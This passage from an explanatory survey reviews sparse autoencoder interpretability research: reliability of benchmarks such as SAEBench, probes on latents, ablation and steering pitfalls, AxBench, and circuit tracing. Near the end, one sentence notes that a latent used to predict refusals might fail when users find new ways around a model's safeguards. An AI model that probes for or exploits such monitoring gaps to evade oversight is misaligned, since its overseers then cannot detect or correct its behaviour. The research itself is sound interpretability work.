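Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched each concept with up to three latents. They studied image models, mainly using bird photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as belly pattern, so their results may not carry over to language. Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did, but every SAE did much worse than ordinary probes trained on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained a good deal of information about the birds that no small group of latents captured.

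They then made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. For example, an image editor changed a plain breast to a spotted one and left the rest of the bird and the background alone. If a latent stands for spotted breasts, it should become active after the edit. This test is close to what Borsboom's account of validity requires.

With the TopK design, larger dictionaries kept matching the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. The larger SAEs would have looked better if judged by the annotations alone. A latent can match the annotation for spotted breasts by responding to a species or setting in which they are common, and a larger dictionary offers more latents that might do so.

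Klotz and colleagues also tested some existing measures of SAE quality on an untrained SAE. One measure gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Another hardly distinguished the untrained SAE from the trained ones, and a third distinguished them on only one of the two collections.

### Other runs and other sizes

Both topics and SAE latents can change with the random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30 percent of their latents (reported in Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

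Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair up the latents of two SAEs and average the similarity within the pairs. For TopK SAEs, this average reached about 0.80 on language model activations. Pairs of SAEs with higher scores also tended to have more similar descriptions. On artificial data, the score was a good guide to how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions.

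Both findings can be right. If 30 percent of the pairs were identical and the rest had an average similarity of 0.71, the overall average would be 0.80. A similarity of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, which few people would call the same direction. The design of the SAE matters too, and TopK also recovered the most directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, along with reconstruction and sparsity.

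The latents an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher asks for. In a larger SAE, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) showed that some latents in a larger SAE add information a smaller one had missed, while others only replace latents the smaller one already had. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, and it split a latent for Einstein into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

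An unstable latent can still capture something the model represents. If a latent predicts whether new texts mention Einstein, that information is in the activations, even if nine other training runs produce no such latent. The instability is a problem for stronger claims. A researcher can't conclude that the model treats Einstein as one concept rather than three, because the number of Einstein latents depends on the size of the dictionary. For the same reason, counting latents doesn't show how many concepts a model has. And if a search of one SAE finds no latent for deception, another training run might still produce one.

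### Probes on latents and probes on activations

Someone who already knows which property to look for can skip the SAE and train an ordinary probe on the activations. That probe is a useful baseline for a probe trained on SAE latents. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information about the text that the activations lack. A probe on latents can do better only if the SAE has arranged the information in a way that is easier to learn from.

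One would expect such an advantage when data are scarce or poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). According to Chanin, they found that probes on latents did worse than plain logistic regression when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results in 2025 on a safety-related probing task.

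In Shen's study, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. The table gives their balanced accuracy in predicting facts about clinical trials from the registered plans, where guessing would score 50. The last column shows results for a simpler probe that uses only whether each latent is present, and only latents whose labels passed a strict test.

| Prediction | Activations | Latents | Well-labelled latents, present or absent |
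|---|---|---|---|
| Will the trial be completed? | 70.4 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Will it last longer than the median? | 74.4 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Will there be serious adverse events? | 81.0 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Will it enrol more people than the median? | 72.1 | 74.1 | 64.0 |

None of the differences between the first two columns is statistically significant. Predictions that people can follow, shown in the last column, score about 2 to 10 points lower than those from the fuller set of latents. Few latents passed the strict test. Of the 11,082 that Shen's language model named, a second model could recognize the right passages from the name for only 1,772, or 16 percent.

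These results make SAEs a doubtful choice for measuring a known property. They matter less when researchers don't yet know what to look for, because training a probe requires choosing a property first. As with hypotheses about texts, it is probably best to find a candidate property with an SAE and then measure it with a probe.

### Which SAE benchmarks are reliable

Much of the evidence for and against SAEs comes from SAEBench, so it matters whether its tests work. Chanin, who helped build the suite, examined six of them. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds and tracked the scores as SAEs trained. Where possible, he also ran the tests on artificial data with known directions.

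Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both failed. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for instance, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so its predictions of profession rely on gender. The test switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. TPP switches off the latents for one profession and checks whether only the classifier for that profession becomes less accurate.

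When these tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. On the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions. SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs, even at the standard setting of ten latents. With 500 latents, SAEs that matched the true directions more closely tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). For TPP at the standard setting, the correlation was about zero.

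Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks about directions the SAEs could be expected to learn. But nearly all the SAEs reached 99 percent accuracy on the easier tasks, even though their match with the true directions varied widely. Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores this way because artificial directions have no meaning for a language model to describe.

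Chanin also estimated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each test can tell them apart with 95 percent confidence:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
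| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These figures cover only the noise in the tests, and retraining the SAE from another random start adds more. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. There was little agreement between the tests on which SAE was best.

The audit makes the SCR and TPP results weak evidence. SCR was one of the tests on which SAEs for the trained Pythia model most clearly beat those for the random one, and TPP was the only test on which the random model's SAEs did better. Sparse probing is now the main evidence that the trained model's latents are better.

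The audit used the same layer of the same language model as Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, so it also helps interpret their results. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.03 lower than the fully trained ones in sparse probing. That difference is within the noise of a single run if they used one latent per concept and the smaller set of datasets. The gap in interpretability was also 0.03, but this is nearly twice the smallest reliable difference for that measure, so the fully trained SAEs were probably slightly more interpretable.

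## Does the model use what an interpretable latent describes?

Google's open model Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked the model's latents by how closely their activations followed its confidence in the right answer to such prompts. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

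Guo and colleagues picked this example after analyzing their data, so it can't show how common such cases are. But it shows that a latent's activation can predict an output well even when the output hardly depends on it. A model uses what a latent describes if its output depends on that representation during normal computation. Researchers have to intervene to test this, though the results of interventions can also mislead.

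### How to edit a latent

Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, or sometimes to its average over other texts. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activation, or fixes the latent at a high value. In each case the researcher changes the code from z to z′ and adds only the difference, D(z′ − z), to the original activation h. For one latent with direction d and activation a, ablation to zero gives h − ad, and fixing the latent at α gives h + (α − a)d.

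Replacing h with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, would also delete the SAE's error. Suppose h is (3, 1), the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0.5), and one latent contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. Later layers depend only on the second number. Ablating the latent with the formula above gives (1, 1), so the output stays the same, as it should. Using the bare reconstruction gives (1, 0.5), so the output halves, and a researcher would wrongly credit the latent with an effect that came from deleting the SAE's error.

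Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead compare the model's output on the unedited reconstruction with its output on the edited one. Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so any difference comes from the latent. The drawback is that later layers receive a slightly wrong activation in both runs.

Editing a latent may produce an activation that never occurs on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit with others, such as an edit of the same size in another direction or one that sets the latent to a value it takes on real text.

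### How an edit can work by a route the model doesn't use

In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a model's activation from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, the component seems to matter for recalling locations.

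Researchers can also copy only the part that lies along one direction v of length 1. If p is the projection of an activation onto v, the patched activation is

h(patched) = h(Rome) + (p(Paris) − p(Rome)) v

A component's activation could consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for the Paris prompt and −1 for the Rome prompt, but no later layer depends on it. The second would push the model towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is zero for every normal prompt. The model gets its answer from other components, which contribute a score of 1 for the Paris prompt and −1 for the Rome prompt. The total score is their score plus three times the second number, and the model answers "Paris" if the total is positive.

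Let v be the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The two projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1). This changes the Rome prompt's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the score from −1 to 2.

| Part copied from the Paris run | Activation in the Rome run | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| First number | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
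| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| Projection onto the diagonal | (0, 1) | 2 | Paris |

The diagonal combines two directions, one that tracks the city but has no effect and one that has an effect but never varies. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the model stores the city there. Copying the whole activation is a useful check because it has no effect in this example.

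This also happens in a real model. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They searched for the direction with the strongest effect and found one that seemed to encode the position of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They don't conclude that patching is useless, because they found another direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of how the model uses it.

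Some researchers who work on such methods reject the word "illusion". The component in the example can also be described by its two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects on the answer cancel on normal prompts. Patching along one of them shows something real about how the model would respond. That is correct, but the model still doesn't use the component, because it contributes nothing to the answer when nobody intervenes.

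Training an SAE on this component would not favor the diagonal, since the second number is always zero. But learned directions are rarely exact, and steering multiplies any error in them. If a latent has the direction (0.995, 0.1), adding ten times that direction makes the second number 1, which is enough to change the answer to "Paris". The risk is greatest when researchers try thousands of latents and report the one with the largest effect.

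### When removing a latent changes nothing

Suppose two routes through a model each add 2 to the score for "Paris", and the model gives that answer if the score is above 1. Ablating a latent on one route lowers the score from 4 to 2, and the model still answers "Paris". Someone who recorded only the answer would conclude that the latent did nothing.

Measuring the score would reveal the effect here, but not if the second route is a backup. Makelov and colleagues mention evidence that some components are normally inactive and become active when a researcher ablates another component. If the backup adds 2 only when the main route fails, the score is 2 both before and after the ablation, even though the model used the main route in the unedited run. A researcher who knew about the backup could show this by ablating both routes together.

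### Latents for single words

Latents that respond to a single word are convenient for causal tests because their correct labels are clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents in SAEs for six language models by selecting those whose directions were close to the model's own vector for one word. They ablated each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 stretches of web text and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into the probability that the word comes next. For comparison, they also ablated other latents from the same SAE that had similar average activations.

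In 178 of the 208 layers tested in full, ablating single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the comparison latents. The last column of the table gives the proportion of latents whose ablation left the word within twice its original rank among candidates read out at the same layer. A high proportion suggests that other directions carry the same information.

| Language model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Word stayed near its rank |
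|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Most of the effects were small. Ablating a latent for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6 percent if the other logits stay the same. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41 percent.

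The effects also depended on layer depth. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early ablations disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as late ones did.

Part of this result is unsurprising given how Cho and colleagues selected latents, because a direction close to the model's representation of a word is likely to raise that word's logit, whatever the SAE has learned. To check for this, they compared the latents with others whose directions were equally close to some word, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. The test also covers only one possible use of a latent, making its own word more likely to come next.

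The differences between SAE families are harder to interpret. In the table, every LlamaScope SAE belongs to a Llama-based model, so the high percentages could come from the models rather than the SAEs. A more informative comparison, within one model, used 627 words that had both a BatchTopK latent and a GemmaScope latent. Ablating the BatchTopK latents disrupted later layers more. How the SAE selects its active latents doesn't seem to explain this, because a comparison that varied only that choice gave the opposite result. So even for a latent with an obvious label, a causal result from one SAE may not hold for another SAE of the same model.

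### The same latent in different contexts

A latent that helps a model copy words should have an effect that depends on which word the model has to copy. Hoang and colleagues included a copying task, in which the prompt contains a random series of words followed by a word such as "enlarged". The series appears again at the end of the prompt, and the model should continue with "enlarged". In other tasks the model had to apply an invented rule, translate a word, or name the country a city is in.

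They used Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs for one of its layers, each with about 65,000 latents. They ablated the same latent in many contexts and recorded how all the output logits changed each time. If the latent always pushed the output the same way, these changes would lie along a single line.

In all three SAEs, latents rarely had effects that varied along just one direction. The effects of latents involved in naming countries often varied along a few directions, while latents involved in copying or applying rules mostly had scattered effects. A label such as "makes 'enlarged' more likely" would be wrong for a copying or rule-applying latent in most contexts, even if the latent always supported the same operation.

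However, we would also expect scattered effects from an edit that merely disturbs the model, so they don't show that a latent performs an operation. The groups also differed greatly in size, with 4 to 25 latents per SAE qualifying for the two tasks with random words and 2,828 to 12,900 for naming countries.

### What activations can predict about edits

Researchers usually choose latents for editing by how their activations vary with some behavior. Guo and colleagues compared this practice with a method that uses the model's gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each number in the activation. For an edit Δ(h) and an output F, they calculate

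average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2, and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit along the latent's direction. Ablating the latent should then lower the output by about 0.1. A latent can be strongly correlated with the output even if the output's slope along its direction is zero.

The tests covered four pairs of models and SAEs on eleven tasks. When ablating a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with only 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe probably did worse because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that was inactive there. Latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation.

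The gradient is much better for choosing which latents to edit, but it has the same weakness as the edits whose effects it predicts. In the Paris example, the slope of the score is 0 for the first number and 3 for the second, so the gradient correctly predicts that adding (1, 1) raises the score by 3, even though the model never uses that route.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines another kind of evidence, the match between a latent's direction and a direction known to be in the model. It uses a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. The study trained SAEs with 128 latents on this network and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. It then ablated and steered each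 matching latent.

In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were causally inert because the latent was never active when the feature was present. A well-trained SAE had only 2 inert matches. The degraded SAE shows how far the geometric score can mislead, but the well-trained one better represents what a competent researcher would face.

Some of these failures come from ignoring the sign. Suppose the network represents "hot" as (1, 0) and "cold" as (−1, 0). A latent with the direction (1, 0) matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign. But SAE activations can't be negative, so the latent is active only for "hot", and ablating it has no effect on a text about cold. Subtracting its direction still makes the network represent "cold". In five such pairs, steering had large and specific effects, while ablation had none.

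The network did use these features, so an inert latent here means the SAE failed to capture something the model relied on. In a small check on GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts had matching latents, and 1 of those latents was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Labels for triggers and labels for effects

A latent that is active on the word "Eiffel" might make "Tower" more likely to come next. It can then be described correctly by its input, as "the word 'Eiffel'", or by its effect on the output, as "predicts 'Tower'". Lamsiyah and colleagues credit this distinction to Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025). Each description needs its own test, because an input description should predict which new texts activate the latent, while an output description should predict how the generated text changes when someone edits the latent.

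Most published labels describe inputs. Hoang and colleagues report that Arad and colleagues (2025) found some latents that mainly capture patterns in the input and others that have an understandable effect on the output. Steering with a latent of the first kind may produce nothing resembling its label.

In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model steered with a latent labeled "alcohol" translated "good evening" into French correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. When steered with a latent labeled "equipment", it answered a question about eco-friendly holidays with advice about shoes. The label "alcohol" describes the effect well, but "equipment" is at best too broad.

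### Do SAEs steer worse than simple methods?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published the best-known comparison of steering methods, *AxBench*. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They then tested whether each method could make the model mention a concept while answering unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

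They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
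| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did much worse than prompting and LoRA, and somewhat worse than difference in means, a very simple method. The last two rows are more relevant to whether the model uses what a latent describes. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering didn't. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. So a direction that detects a concept very well can still be poor at steering the model toward it.

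Wu and colleagues thought bad labels partly explained the poor SAE results. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by replacing the published labels. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. They discarded rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

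Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a partial rebuttal of AxBench, but the two studies addressed different questions. Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on their list, including concepts the SAE handled badly, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a good match. The choice of latents mattered, because the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old published labels.

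The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, not the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did run prompting on the new tags, and it improved as well, perhaps because tags like "baseball" are easier to follow, so LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still beat the SAEs overall, and SAE steering worked poorly on a Llama model.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each latent, and they write that AxBench used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain why the results differ. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried sparser SAEs, which made little difference.

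SAEs appear to contain some latents that steer well, but published labels appear to be a bad way to find them. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another benchmark, which measured how well a method controls the language a model answers in. Difference in means scored 84.5, and a similar method using SAE latents scored 42.3, though the two used different layers.

These scores measure how useful a latent is for control. A model steered with the "China" latent described the sights of Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The answer scored zero because it ignored the instruction, even though the label had predicted the effect very well. Jørgensen and Hansen's latents scored nearly as well as prompting when only the concept rating counted, which is decent evidence for the latents' output labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that successful steering can confirm what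 a latent stands for. The Paris example is a reason to doubt this, because a strong edit can produce the expected text through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Circuits of latents

The strongest evidence that models use what latents describe comes from studies that trace several latents through a computation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) choose a behavior, such as matching a verb to its subject, and use gradients to estimate how much each latent contributes to it. They keep the latents with large contributions, estimate which ones influence which, and check the result by ablation. Because the SAE doesn't reconstruct everything, they also include its errors in the circuit as separate parts.

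One application, which the SCR benchmark automates, started with a classifier that relied on gender to recognize professions. People read the labels of the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed the latents that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender when tested on data where gender and profession were unrelated. People had correctly predicted from the labels which edits would help, and the predictions concerned something the classifier was already doing. This is much better evidence of use than making a model talk about a bridge. SCR is unreliable as a score for comparing SAEs, but that doesn't invalidate this result.

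A circuit can still be wrong or incomplete. If much of the computation passes through the SAE's errors, that part has no label. If a circuit has an arrow from one latent to another, Lamsiyah and colleagues would want a direct test that changing the first changes the second. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper on causal inference in interpretability, adds that ablating a circuit shows only what happens on the prompts tested. It doesn't rule out other circuits that would pass the same test, and some circuits that seemed to explain a behavior have failed on new kinds of input.

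### What the laboratories now say

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a large collection of SAEs, GemmaScope, in 2024. In March 2025, after disappointing results with probes on latents, the team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. That December, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the attempt to reverse-engineer models completely had made too little progress, and that researchers should judge their methods by measurable results on specific tasks.

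On that view, a latent that helps with a task is worth having even if nobody knows whether the model uses it. The paper on causal inference accepts that this can work, but points out that success on a test task predicts success in other situations only under certain conditions, which researchers need to state. For example, a latent that is merely correlated with refusals in the test data might fail to predict them when users try a new way around the model's safeguards.

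*Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict a model component's output from its input. A transcoder's latents are therefore meant to describe a step in the computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the model's state at one point. This comes closer to showing what the model uses, but a transcoder could predict the right output by a different method from the component's own. Anthropic's team therefore checks the circuits it finds by intervening on the original model.
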